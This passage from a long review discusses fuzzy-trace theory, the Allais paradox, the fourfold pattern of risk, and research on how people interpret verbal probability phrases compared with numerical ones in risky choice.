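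The model also predicted fairly well what individuals do when they see both versions of a problem. In an experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir with 287 people, it predicted that 194 would make the same choice twice and that 74 would show the usual framing effect. The actual numbers were 206 and 60. *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018), Broniatowski and Reyna's fuller account of the model, reports correct predictions for 82 of 88 pairs of studies and for 153 of 170 individual studies. The pairs include experiments that delete parts of the options to strengthen or remove the contrast between some and none.

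### The Allais paradox

Allais's two choices are a good test of the theory because the categorical level separates the options in only one of them.

| Choice | Option | Expected value | Categorical gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: $1 million for certain | $1 million | Some money |
| First | B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1.39 million | Some money or no money |
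| Second | C: 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | $0.11 million | Some money or no money |
| Second | D: 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing | $0.50 million | Some money or no money |

Many people choose A and then D. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, explains this as a move from the categorical to the ordinal level. In the first choice, only B could leave a person with nothing, so people take A. In the second, both options could, so the simplest gist doesn't distinguish them, and people compare less money with more money and take D. The expected value of the riskier option is $390,000 higher in both choices, so the switch to the riskier option must come from the other two levels.

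Wubin and Ren also attribute the first choice to the appeal of certainty, but Reyna emphasises the possibility of getting nothing. If the worst outcome of B were $10,000 instead of $0, both options would guarantee some money, so the categorical level would no longer favour A. More people should then choose B, even though only A would be certain.

Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave both Allais choices and two framing problems to 648 college students and 259 accountants. In the first Allais choice, 54% of the students took the riskier option over a certain million. In the second, 90% took the riskier option. Just over half of the students chose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Among the rest, 259 students switched from the safer option to the riskier one, which is the Allais paradox,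 and 26 switched the other way. The accountants' answers were similar.

Reyna and colleagues did not fit the voting formula to these answers. The table applies it with the weights of 1 and the b of 0.25 from the $180 example.

| Problem | Votes (categorical, ordinal, interval) | Predicted share taking the riskier option | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, gains | −1, 0, 0 | 32% | 30% |
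| Framing, losses | +1, 0, 0 | 78% | 65% |
| Allais, first choice | −1, 0, +1 | 56% | 54% |
| Allais, second choice | 0, +1, +1 | 90% | 90% |

Three of the four predictions are within two percentage points. This accuracy is remarkable because Broniatowski and Reyna had picked the parameters years earlier for a different example, though some of it must be luck. The last prediction also depends on a generous reading of the ordinal level. Option D has the bigger prize but a slightly smaller chance of winning, so under the strict rule the ordinal vote should be 0, which would lower the prediction to 78%. Reyna and colleagues get a vote for D by treating 10% and 11% as roughly the same. They cite Rubinstein and Leland, who both proposed this kind of similarity judgment.

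Reyna and colleagues also compare the first Allais choice with the gain version of the framing problems. Categorical and ordinal comparisons give the same results in both, but only the Allais gamble has a higher expected value than the sure option, and more people took it than took the framing gamble. They conclude that people process the exact numbers alongside the gist. But people may instead have noticed that the Allais gamble was much safer. It leaves a person with nothing only 1% of the time, while the gamble in the disease problem fails to save anyone two-thirds of the time.

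### The size of the chance

Wubin and Ren's theory puts a 5% chance of a prize in the category "small" and a 90% chance in "large". Fuzzy-trace theory puts both in the same category, because in either case the person might not get the prize. Reyna describes such outcomes, at the simplest level of gist, as possibilities rather than probabilities. The categories in fuzzy-trace theory also have no stand-in values. People only need to know that some money is better than none, so there is no reason for the value of a gamble to jump at 35% or any other boundary between small and medium. For gains, the important boundary is between a certain prize and an uncertain one.

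The idea that people judge "a small chance of a lot of money" fits better at the ordinal level, where a gamble can offer "more money with less chance" than the alternative. But when the alternative is a smaller sure amount, that phrase describes a 5% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $250 equally well. It also doesn't determine which option people will choose, since they want both more money and more chance.

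The size of the chance can therefore affect choices only through the exact numbers. Suppose a person chooses between $30 for certain and a gamble, which is a 50% chance of $60 in one case and a 25% chance of $120 in another. Every option has an expected value of $30 and the votes are identical in both cases, so people should be equally willing to take either gamble. *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals* (Reyna, 2023) reports that adolescents and adults took more risks as the chance of winning rose in gambles of this kind. In another experiment, risk-taking fell as the chance rose, probably because the sure amount rose too. Reyna says that results on probability should inspire new theoretical work.

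### Why would anyone gamble on an unlikely gain?

The main difficulty is that the categorical level explains only half of the fourfold pattern. "Some money for certain" is better than "some money or no money" whether the chance of winning is 5% or 95%, so this level always favours the sure gain. For losses, it always favours the gamble. That accounts for caution about likely gains and boldness about likely losses, but people also tend to gamble on unlikely gains and avoid gambling on unlikely losses. If a person can have $5 for certain or a 5% chance of $100, the expected values are equal and the ordinal vote is 0. With the earlier parameters, the theory predicts that only 32% will gamble.

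Tversky and Kahneman's figures make the problem worse. The median certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, so at least half of the students valued the gamble above a sure $10, although both the categorical and the interval votes favour the $10. For a 95% chance of $100 the median was $78, so at least half preferred a sure $80, although the interval vote favours the gamble. Changing the parameters does not help. If c is the weight on the categorical vote and i the weight on the interval vote, a majority for the unlikely gamble requires b > c + i, and a majority for the sure $80 requires b < c − i. Both can be true only if i is negative, which would mean that a higher expected value makes an option less attractive.

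One response is that the fourfold pattern does not appear in ordinary choices. *What is the Gist of the Fourfold Pattern of Risk?* (2019), a conference presentation, describes an online experiment in which people choosing between two options were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, at both low and high probabilities. The presenters note that earlier evidence for the fourfold pattern came mainly from tasks that ask people what price they would accept, and conclude that the pattern seems limited to comparisons of exact numbers. This may be right for single choices, but Tversky and Kahneman found the pattern without asking for prices. However, their students saw the sure amounts in a list, which may have drawn their attention to the numbers.

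Fuzzy-trace theory also allows a different reply, which is that people can categorize an amount above zero as nil, as Reyna says. If $5 is virtually nothing, the choice is between "no money" and "some money or no money", so people prefer the gamble. Similarly, a certain loss of $5 becomes "no loss", which is better than perhaps losing $100, so people pay to avoid the risk. Sums such as $80 or $95 are too large to ignore, so the predictions for likely gains and losses don't change.

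This also solves the problem with the parameters. If $10 counts as nothing, the categorical vote switches to the unlikely gamble. With weights of 2 on the categorical vote and 1 on the interval vote, and b = 0, the formula predicts that 73% of people take the 5% chance of $100 over $10, and that 73% take the certain $80 over the 95% chance.

The 1992 data for gains give this reply some support. If people treat every sum below some threshold as nothing, they should price very unlikely gambles at about that threshold, whatever the expected value. The median answers for a 1% chance of $200, a 1% chance of $400 and a 5% chance of $100 were all within $2 of $12, although the expected values ranged from $2 to $5. The answers for the matching losses varied too much for any single threshold to fit them.

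The reply is much less useful if researchers can decide that a sum counted as nothing only after seeing the choices. Reyna denies that gist is speculation after the fact, and says that research on how people represent words, pictures and numbers shows which gist to expect. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, an early version of the model, knowledge of the subject matter determines which gist people form in each context. That is plausible, since a 20% chance, as Reyna points out, is low for rain but high for a heart attack. But this doesn't settle how small a sum has to be to count as virtually nothing. In the 2016 model, every amount has to count as either "some" or "none", and Broniatowski and Reyna give no cut-off for small sums.

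The theory's prediction also depends on whether the cut-off is a fixed sum or varies with the prize. Hardly anyone would call $50,000 nothing, so with a fixed cut-off, most people should prefer a sure $50,000 to a 5% chance of $1 million. If the cut-off varies with the prize, $50,000 may seem like nothing next to $1 million, and people may gamble as they did for $100. The theory is compatible with both results until someone specifies the cut-off.

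Small probabilities raise a similar problem. If people can treat $5 as nothing, they can presumably treat a 5% chance as no chance, and then they would choose the certain $5. But Reyna's explanation of the first choice in the Allais paradox requires people to take a 1% chance of nothing seriously. If they dismissed it, both options would offer "some money", and the categorical level would give them no reason to choose A. The theory therefore assumes that people ignore a small sum in one problem and notice a tiny probability in another, without a general rule for either.

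In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) found a comparable gap in framing problems. Broniatowski and Reyna do not specify how people compare "400 people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". DeKay had to test three versions of fuzzy-trace theory because the theory "does not always make clear predictions".

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the gist separately. In the 2019 experiment, they recorded whether participants saw quantities as "some" or "none", and the strength of the effects varied with the answers. A stricter test would ask people beforehand whether $5 is virtually nothing and whether a 5% chance is virtually no chance. Those who dismiss only the $5 should then take the gamble, and those who dismiss only the 5% chance should take the money.

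## Language studies: which numbers people call a small chance

Wubin and Ren assumed that people consider any chance up to 35% small and treat it as 30%. Psychologists have asked people for decades what phrases like "a small chance" mean, and the answers provide an independent check on these figures. In nearly all of these studies, however, participants translate a phrase into a number, whereas someone who judges a gamble by substitution has to translate the number into a phrase.

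### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to give people a phrase and ask which percentage it stands for. Kucharski did this in *CAPphrase* with an online quiz of more than 5,000 people, most of them in Britain or the United States. Thimons (2026) calculated the typical answers and their spread in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column of the table leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

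| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Little chance | 10% | 5–20% |
| Chances are slight | 10% | 5–25% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% |
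| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

The quiz did not include "a small chance", but it had two similar phrases, "little chance" and "chances are slight", both with a median of 10%. Their medians were also 10% in *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to write "slight chance" of rain only for 10% or 20%, according to *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995). These figures are all well below the 30% that Wubin and Ren assumed for a small chance. However, in *Decisions based on verbal probabilities* (Honda, Matsuka and Ueda, 2017), students in Japan placed "a small possibility" that a treatment would help at 35%. They placed "some possibility" lower, at 23%, so the English translations may not match the Japanese phrases very well.

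People disagree most about phrases in the middle of the scale. British intelligence analysts officially use "realistic possibility" to mean a 40–50% chance, but a tenth of the quiz answers were 25% or less and another tenth were 80% or more. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) also found large differences in how 881 Dutch speakers interpreted such phrases. Two people who both base a decision on whether a chance is "small" may therefore disagree about whether 20% qualifies.

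Phrases that sound like opposites don't necessarily get probabilities that add up to 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than 21%. People also tend to round the numbers they give. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the quiz answers were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one person in five rounded every answer. An answer of 10% may therefore be only approximate, as a phrase is.

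Suppose a person replaces each stated probability with a phrase and then values the phrase at its median percentage. If 5% becomes "little chance" and 95% becomes "a very good chance", a 5% chance of $100 is worth $10 and a 95% chance is worth $80. Tversky and Kahneman's students gave median answers of $14 and $78. But the person could just as well call 5% "a remote chance" and 95% "almost certain". The medians for those phrases are 5% and 95%, so the gambles would be worth $5 and $95, with no distortion.

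English has enough phrases to get close to most percentages. Translating numbers into words and back produces the fourfold pattern only if people settle for a coarse phrase when a finer one is available. The quiz shows which phrases people have available, but not whether they settle for coarse ones when valuing a gamble.

### How well a phrase fits each number

A phrase fits some probabilities better than others, which a single percentage can't show. Researchers can measure this with a membership function, which gives each probability a score from 0 (the phrase does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). An experimenter shows a person a series of probabilities, often as coloured sectors on a spinner, and asks how well the phrase describes each. In another version, the experimenter shows two spinners and asks which one the phrase fits better, and by how much.

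The scores also yield a single number for the phrase. One choice is the peak, the probability with the highest score. Another is an average in which each probability counts in proportion to its score:

W = Σ p·m(p) / Σ m(p)

Here m(p) is the score of probability p. Suppose someone gives "a small chance" a score of 1 at 10%, 0.6 at 20%, 0.3 at 30%, 0.1 at 40%, and 0 at every higher multiple of 10%. The scores add up to 2, and the probabilities multiplied by their scores add up to 0.35. The weighted average W is therefore 0.35/2 = 0.175, or 17.5%, which is higher than the 10% where the score peaks.

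The gap arises because a phrase for low probabilities has little room below its peak and plenty above it. The reverse holds for high probabilities. Someone who acted on the average would value a 10% chance of $100 at $17.50 and, if the high phrase were an exact mirror image, a 90% chance at $82.50. That person would be risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second. Wallsten and Budescu assume something similar to a stand-in value. In their account, people keep a vague range in mind until they have to decide, then narrow it, possibly to a single point. They don't test this background assumption directly, and it doesn't require the point to be the average.

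Membership functions confirm that phrases are vague even for a single person. In a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues, people gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible". The functions also differ in shape between people. In a later study, two-thirds of the functions for "unlikely" peaked in the middle, and a quarter fell steadily as the probability rose from zero. The smallest chances are the best examples of "unlikely" in the falling functions but fit less well in the peaked ones, perhaps because people have stronger phrases for them.

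If the boundaries between verbal categories are gradual even for one person, that person's average valuation may rise smoothly across a boundary instead of jumping. Researchers should then look for flat valuations in the range of probabilities that a phrase fits fully.

### Chances below one percent

There are too few phrases to distinguish between very small chances. "Almost no chance" was the lowest phrase in the quiz, and about nine in ten people gave it 1% or more. Official scales have the same gap. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares several, including a nine-step scale from the European Food Safety Authority. The lowest step on that scale, "almost impossible", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so the same phrase describes a chance of one in 200 and one in two million.

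People who rely on ordinary phrases for very small chances can hardly avoid coarse ones. A 0.01% chance of $10,000 has an expected value of $1. If a person calls it "almost no chance" and treats that as 2%, they will value the gamble at $200. If the same phrase leads them to dismiss the chance, they will value it at nothing. The vocabulary is compatible with both reactions, but it does suggest that chances of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 should feel much the same.

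Even this is uncertain, because a scale from 0 to 100 encourages whole-number answers and the quiz may have missed finer distinctions. People also have familiar phrases that contain a number, such as "one in a million".

### Comparing words and numbers against the clock

The idea that people replace numerical probabilities with verbal concepts would be easier to believe if they handled phrases and percentages in the same way. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, tested this by timing 20 English speakers as they compared probabilities. They used seven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and seven percentages, from 5% to 95%. A screen showed two at a time, and the person pressed a button to pick the higher probability or, in another session, the lower. The percentages were spelled out ("twenty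 %") so that they would take about as long to read as the phrases. Every pair appeared at least twice in each session.

People typically took about 1.1 seconds to compare two numbers, and about 1.6 seconds to compare two phrases or a phrase and a number. They were also less consistent with phrases. When the same pair came up again, they contradicted themselves in 1.7% of cases for two numbers, 9.3% for two phrases and 12.4% for mixed pairs.

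All three kinds of pair still showed two effects that also appear when people compare digits, animal sizes and other quantities. People decided faster when the two items were further apart, and when both items were high, they picked the higher one faster than the lower one. After the timed part, participants judged how much more certain one item was than the other. Their judgments fitted a single line, on which "possible" fell next to 50%, and "likely" and "probable" fell between 65% and 80%. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues concluded that people represent words and numbers on the same mental scale.

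A second experiment, with 12 new participants, measured each person's membership functions and used them to predict response times. The key predictor was overlap, the highest score that two items share at any one probability. An exact 20% overlaps by 0.6 with the invented "small chance" above, because the phrase scores 0.6 at 20%. For a typical participant, distance alone accounted for 27% of the variation in response times. Adding overlap raised this to 38%, and allowing extra time for any pair that contained a phrase raised it to 46%. Overlap also explains why participants responded no faster to mixed pairs than to pairs of phrases, even though one item in each mixed pair was exact. The numbers lay within the range of several phrases.

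The evidence for a single scale is good but not conclusive, because someone with two scales and a quick way of translating between them would probably show the same two effects. The results fit less well with the idea that people automatically convert numbers into concepts. If they did, comparing two numbers should take the longest, because it would need two conversions, but it took the least time. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues assume that people convert in the other direction, settling on a single value for a vague phrase and then comparing it as they would a number. But picking the higher of two percentages is very easy, and people may still use concepts when they have to weigh a percentage against a sum of money.

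### The same words in different settings

Reyna's example of a 20% chance, which is low for rain and high for a heart attack, is about turning a number into a concept. Most of the experimental evidence is about turning a concept into a number, and there too people take into account how common the event is. In one of the studies that Wallsten and Budescu review, weather forecasters read the word "chance" in medical statements. On average, they took it to mean 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained, which is common, and 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare. In rain forecasts, these forecasters may use "chance" only for 30%, 40% or 50%, but after years of working with that definition they still did not apply it to the medical statements.

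Participants in an experiment don't know how often people usually win $100 in a psychology laboratory, so they may judge whether a 5% chance is small by comparing it with the other gambles they are shown, much as Tee and Taylor's participants seem to have done with roulette wheels.

The severity of an outcome can also affect which probability people attach to a word. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine their doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and "possibly" from deafness, two conditions that were about equally common. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. On average, the ratings peaked at 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

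Bonnefon and Villejoubert propose that patients hear "possibly" as a polite way of breaking bad news, rather than thinking of higher probabilities because they are worried. When asked whether the doctor was being tactful or was unsure, 60% of participants chose tactful for deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was unsure about both, the difference vanished, with peaks at 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. These people still regarded deafness as worse, so worry alone should have made their figure for deafness higher. However, they were not a random subset, and people who read the word the same way both times may just be more consistent.

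If politeness is the cause, severity should have little effect on how people classify the probability in an ordinary gamble, because an experimenter who announces a 5% chance of losing $100 has no bad news to soften. However, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, mention evidence that people sometimes read even a number as an attempt to soften bad news, so the effect may not be limited to words.

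Juanchich and colleagues also show why researchers cannot use a table of the numbers people assign to phrases to work out which phrase people would use for a given number. People translate "it is possible that the battery will last 3 hours" as about 50%. In the experiment, 50 people used a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted to complete sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". They did the same with similar charts for a diet and for jeans that shrink. About three-quarters chose the longest time or the largest amount on the chart, though such extremes make up only 5–10% of cases in charts of this kind. Someone who thinks of a 5% chance of $100 as "possibly $100" is therefore using the word normally, but the usual translation of about 50% would overstate the chance tenfold.

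### Winning and not winning

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but direct attention to different outcomes. "A small chance" directs attention to the event happening, and "unlikely" to the event not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. People also add reasons that match a phrase's direction. They say that a horse has a chance *because* it is in excellent shape, but that its victory is not certain *because* it was injured recently.

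Honda and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Teigen and Brun in which some participants read that there was "some possibility" that a treatment would help a patient, and others read that it was "quite uncertain". The two groups translated their phrases into almost the same probability, 31.7% and 31.3%, but 91% of the first group would recommend the treatment, compared with 32% of the second. Honda and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 phrases and 60 Japanese students. At similar levels of certainty, the students recommended a treatment more strongly after a positive phrase than after a negative one.

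This is a problem for any theory that gives each category one stand-in value. If "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" both stand for 31%, the theory predicts the same decision for both. It also means that someone who rewords a 5% chance of winning $100 as "a small chance of winning" will see the gamble more favourably than someone who rewords it as "unlikely to win". For a 5% chance of losing $100, "a small chance of losing" makes the risk seem larger, while "unlikely to lose" makes it easier to ignore.

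Directionality could even produce the whole fourfold pattern, if people use positive phrases for low probabilities and negative phrases for high ones. A 95% chance of $100 would then be "not quite certain", which draws attention to the chance of getting nothing and makes a sure sum attractive. People might choose phrases this way because, according to Juanchich and colleagues, speakers use a positive phrase when they compare a probability with a lower one and a negative phrase when they compare it with a higher one. If people compare 5% with no chance at all and 95% with certainty, they will describe 5% positively and 95% negatively, as this explanation requires.

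But this combines findings about conversation with an assumption about private thought. In conversation, the choice of phrase carries information. A doctor who says "some possibility" may be hinting that things look better than expected, and Honda and colleagues argue that the listener is sensible to take the hint. A person judging a gamble alone gets no such hint from their own wording. A fair test has to give people the same gamble in words and in numbers and compare their choices.

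### From word counts to a weighting curve

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown gave language a different role in 2006, in a theory called decision by sampling. According to Stewart (2009), in *Decision by sampling*, people judge a value by comparing it with a few others that come to mind and counting how often it compares favourably, rather than by using a built-in curve to turn probabilities into weights. If someone compares £12 with remembered amounts of £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82, it is larger than two of the five, so its subjective value is 2/5.

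To apply this to probabilities, Stewart, Chater and Brown needed to know which probabilities people have in memory. Since people mostly talk about uncertainty in words, they counted phrases in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts and speech, and assigned each phrase the average probability people associate with it. The weight of a probability is the share of the counted phrases that express a lower one. Words at the extremes, such as "never" and "always", are far more common than "a fair chance", so the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between, much like Tversky and Kahneman's.

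For the phrases in memory to produce the weights on the 1992 curve, 13 out of every 100 must express a chance below 5%, 29 between 5% and 50%, 29 between 50% and 90%, and 29 above 90%. There must therefore be about four times as many phrases per percentage point at the ends of the scale as in the middle.

Deriving decision weights from word counts assumes that memory mirrors the corpus and that people draw on memory at random. Stewart concedes that "sampling is surely not random", but thinks the argument holds without that assumption. The counts must also reflect talk about likelihood, which is doubtful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study in which American speakers used 39% of probability terms to be polite rather than to express likelihood. "Never" and "always", which make the ends of the curve steep, raise a similar doubt, because someone who says "I never eat breakfast" is describing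 a habit.

The words for zero also make the weight jump as soon as winning becomes possible, because any chance above zero is higher than every "never" and "impossible" in memory. If few phrases express a chance between zero and 1%, a chance of one in a million gets almost the same weight as one in 100. Weights like these can't describe people who ignore very small probabilities.

Stewart and Simpson turned the theory into a model of choice in 2008. In the model, a person keeps comparing prizes and probabilities, half the time with others in the problem and half the time with values from memory, until one gamble is far enough ahead. With no parameters adjusted, the model predicted the majority choice in all 16 of the problems they took from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Stewart and Simpson also varied the model, for example by making all values in memory equally common, and report that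 the direction of its predictions held across a wide range of variations. The model's success is impressive, but it is little evidence about word counts, because the model can evidently do well without the pattern that the corpus supplied.

Honda and colleagues extended the theory to directionality. They suppose that a positive phrase brings lower probabilities to mind, so a 30% chance looks good by comparison. Their model fitted most students' ratings well, but it had two adjustable parameters for every eight ratings, and the main analysis excluded the 15 students (of 60) for whom the fit was poor.

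The best evidence that people judge numbers by comparing them with others comes from experiments on amounts of money. In 2003, Stewart and colleagues asked people to pick a gamble's certainty equivalent from a list. People tended to pick from the middle of the list, so they valued the same gamble more highly when the list contained larger sums, even though these mistakes cost them money. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested also chose from lists, so their answers may partly reflect the amounts listed. But people in these experiments compared sums on the page and didn't need to recall phrases from memory.

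Even if decision by sampling is right about probabilities, it differs from substitution because the person still treats a stated 5% as 5% while comparing it with the phrases in memory. The two ideas lead to different predictions for someone who has just seen a long series of gambles with chances of 1% or 2%. Under decision by sampling, a 5% chance should then get more weight, because it is higher than more of the chances that come to mind. If the person instead treats all of these as "a small chance" with a fixed stand-in value, the earlier gambles should make no difference.

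## Experiments that state the same gamble in words and in numbers

Someone who turns 5% into "a small chance" before choosing should make the same choice when an experimenter states the probability as "a small chance". But people who turn words into numbers would also choose the same way in both formats, so matching choices alone don't show that people replace numbers with words.

A difference between the formats is more informative if the phrase and the number mean the same thing to the participant. If an experimenter pairs "likely" with 75% and a participant takes "likely" to mean 65%, the participant should value the verbal gamble less, however they reach their decision. Some researchers avoid this problem by using each participant's own phrases. Others rely on average translations, or compare only participants whose translations match the numbers.

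How finely people distinguish between probabilities would separate the two explanations better than their average choices do. Someone who sees only the word "likely" can't tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance. If people substitute words for percentages, their answers to percentages should be just as coarse as their answers to phrases.

### Prices for gambles in people's own words

In an early comparison from 1988, Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten showed people spinners with 11 different probabilities and let them describe each in their own words. Twenty people came up with 111 different phrases. Participants then bid for gambles with gains or losses, and their bids served as certainty equivalents. The probability appeared as a number, as the shaded part of a circle, or as a phrase the participant had supplied earlier. In another experiment, participants rated how attractive the gambles were.

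Wallsten and Budescu report that bids, ratings and decision times were almost identical in all three formats. People did only slightly better with numbers, winning 1.2% more on the gains and losing 4.7% less on the losses.

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, use this result to argue against the idea, made popular by Ellsberg's urns, that people generally dislike vague odds. Phrases and shaded circles are vaguer than percentages, so people who dislike vagueness should have valued the numerical gambles more highly. Instead, participants priced the gambles roughly the same. However, they had chosen the phrases themselves and presumably knew what they meant by them, which may have removed much of the vagueness.

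People priced gambles similarly whether the chance was shown as a circle, in words or in numbers. Since a circle contains neither words nor numbers, people may convert all three formats into a rough sense of how big the chance is, rather than turning numbers into words or words into numbers. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they timed people comparing phrases and percentages.

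The participants applied each phrase to a wider range of spinners than they did each number. This lowered their earnings very little, which shows that earnings are a poor measure of how finely people distinguish probabilities. Someone who bids $75 for both a 70% and an 80% chance of $100 is only $5 off each time, once too high and once too low. The same person could be just as imprecise with percentages, and the average bids would not show it.

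### Forecasts passed from one person to another

In 1990, Budescu and Wallsten removed the advantage bidders had when the phrases were their own. A forecaster looked at a spinner and sent a second person either a number or a phrase for the probability. The second person saw only this message and bid for the gamble. Average bids were again the same for numbers and phrases.

*Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) used real uncertain events from a basketball game instead of spinners. Sports writers and sportscasters forecast the events, such as whether one player would score more points than another. Students then ranked gambles on these events, knowing the forecasts and the amounts of money but not what the events were. They ranked the gambles well above chance, and equally well with verbal and numerical forecasts.

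Erev and Cohen also asked which format people preferred. The experts wanted to give their forecasts in words, but most of the students wanted to receive numbers, and 47% of the students wanted to give words and receive numbers. The preference for receiving numbers is a little odd if people reduce percentages to phrases anyway, but they may prefer to choose the phrase themselves.

The averages agree surprisingly well, given how differently people interpret phrases. Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that a person who has to act on a phrase first ignores the probabilities it fits poorly, then picks one of the others at random, favoring those it fits better. In the invented example from the discussion of vocabulary, "small chance" fits 10% perfectly, with a score of 1, and 20% with a score of 0.6. A person who ignores every probability with a score below 0.5 picks 10% in 1/1.6, or 62.5%,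 of their decisions and 20% in the rest. A small chance of $100 is then worth $10 to them on some occasions and $20 on others, or $13.75 on average.

This would make people's answers to phrases less consistent without changing the average much. Wallsten and Budescu report that decisions did vary somewhat more with verbal forecasts than with numerical ones. In their account, people turn words into numbers, so the two formats could produce similar results even if people never replace numbers with verbal concepts.

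González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten found a difference in 1994 that the averages had hidden. They asked people to rank sets of gambles in which the bigger prizes always had the smaller chances. In half of the sets, the gambles with the bigger prizes also had the higher expected values, as with an 80% chance of $10, a 50% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $60. In the other half, the gambles with the better chances did, as with an 80% chance of $10, a 50% chance of $12 and a 20% chance of $20. (The amounts here are only illustrations.)

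People tended to rank the gambles by prize when the forecasts were in words and by probability when the forecasts were in numbers. Each habit helped in half of the sets and hurt in the other half, so overall performance was the same. Wallsten and Budescu infer that people give more weight to whatever they know more precisely, and a dollar amount is more precise than a phrase.

This result is hard to reconcile with substitution. If people reworded percentages by themselves, their numerical rankings should have followed the prizes, as the verbal rankings did. Thinking of a gamble as "a small chance of a lot of money" may still well draw attention to the money, as the verbal rankings suggest.

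### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves when they choose between two gambles and later put a price on each. For example, one gamble has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are $3.95 and $3.94. Many people would choose the first gamble, which is very likely to pay, but put a higher price on the second, which can pay more. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Slovic and Lichtenstein found it in three experiments, with both buying and selling prices, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*.

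No theory that gives each gamble a single value can explain this, because the gamble with the higher value should win both times. That includes substitution with fixed stand-in values. Tversky and colleagues suggested in 1988 that money counts for more in pricing because the answer is itself a sum of money. In a simple version of their model, a chance p of winning m dollars has the value

V = p × m^α

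where α is the weight of the prize relative to the probability. A 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30 both have an expected value of $9. If α is 0.8 when a person chooses, the values are 5.7 and 4.6, so the person chooses the likely win. If α is 1.1 when the same person sets a price, the values are 11.3 and 12.6, so the long shot gets the higher price.

González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, tested whether stating probabilities in words or in numbers affects preference reversals. Six analysts estimated the chances of various events in both formats. Sixty other people used each kind of estimate to choose between gambles on those events and to bid for them. They showed the usual preference reversals with numbers but significantly fewer with words, because words made them less risk-averse when choosing and did not change their bids.

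In the model, a vaguer probability has less weight, so α rises. If it rises from 0.8 towards 1 when people choose, the likely win loses its advantage and reversals become less common. The format may not have affected bids because people already rely mostly on the prizes when they bid.

The choices may instead have changed because people misread the phrases. Wallsten and Budescu report that people tend to read someone else's phrase as closer to 50% than the sender intended. A 90% chance might thus become 80%, and a 30% chance 35%. The likely win would then be worth $8 and the long shot $10.50, so more people would choose the long shot even if they weighted probabilities as before. But such a misreading should have changed the bids as well, so a change in weights explains the results better.

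The reduction is hard to explain if people automatically turn percentages into phrases, because they would then be choosing between phrases in both conditions and should reverse their preferences equally often. Substitution could still occur if people understand their own rewording better than an analyst's phrase and so give it more weight. This is plausible, but a phrase people think of themselves would then affect their choices differently from the same phrase in print, and experiments with printed phrases would reveal little about substitution.

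### Choosing between a phrase and a sure sum

Direct choices between a gamble and a sure sum are closer to the usual tests of risk attitude. In *ERP Correlates of Verbal and Numerical Probabilities in Risky Choices*, Li, Du and colleagues (2016) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 Chinese students while each made 486 such choices, one of which counted for real money. The sure option was always 10 yuan. The gamble offered 20, 30 or 40 yuan with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%, or with a "low", "medium" or "high" possibility. An earlier group had translated the three phrases as 20%, 53% and 78% on average, close to the numbers used.

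| Chance of winning | Gambles accepted, words | Gambles accepted, numbers | Response time, words | Response time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (20%) | 14% | 13% | 748 ms | 709 ms |
| Medium (50%) | 76% | 76% | 740 ms | 712 ms |
| High (80%) | 92% | 99% | 663 ms | 613 ms |

The choices did not differ significantly between the formats, but the students took about 40 milliseconds longer with words. Like the times that Jaffe-Katz and colleagues measured, this delay counts against the idea that people convert numbers into words, though it is so short that it may come from reading the phrases.

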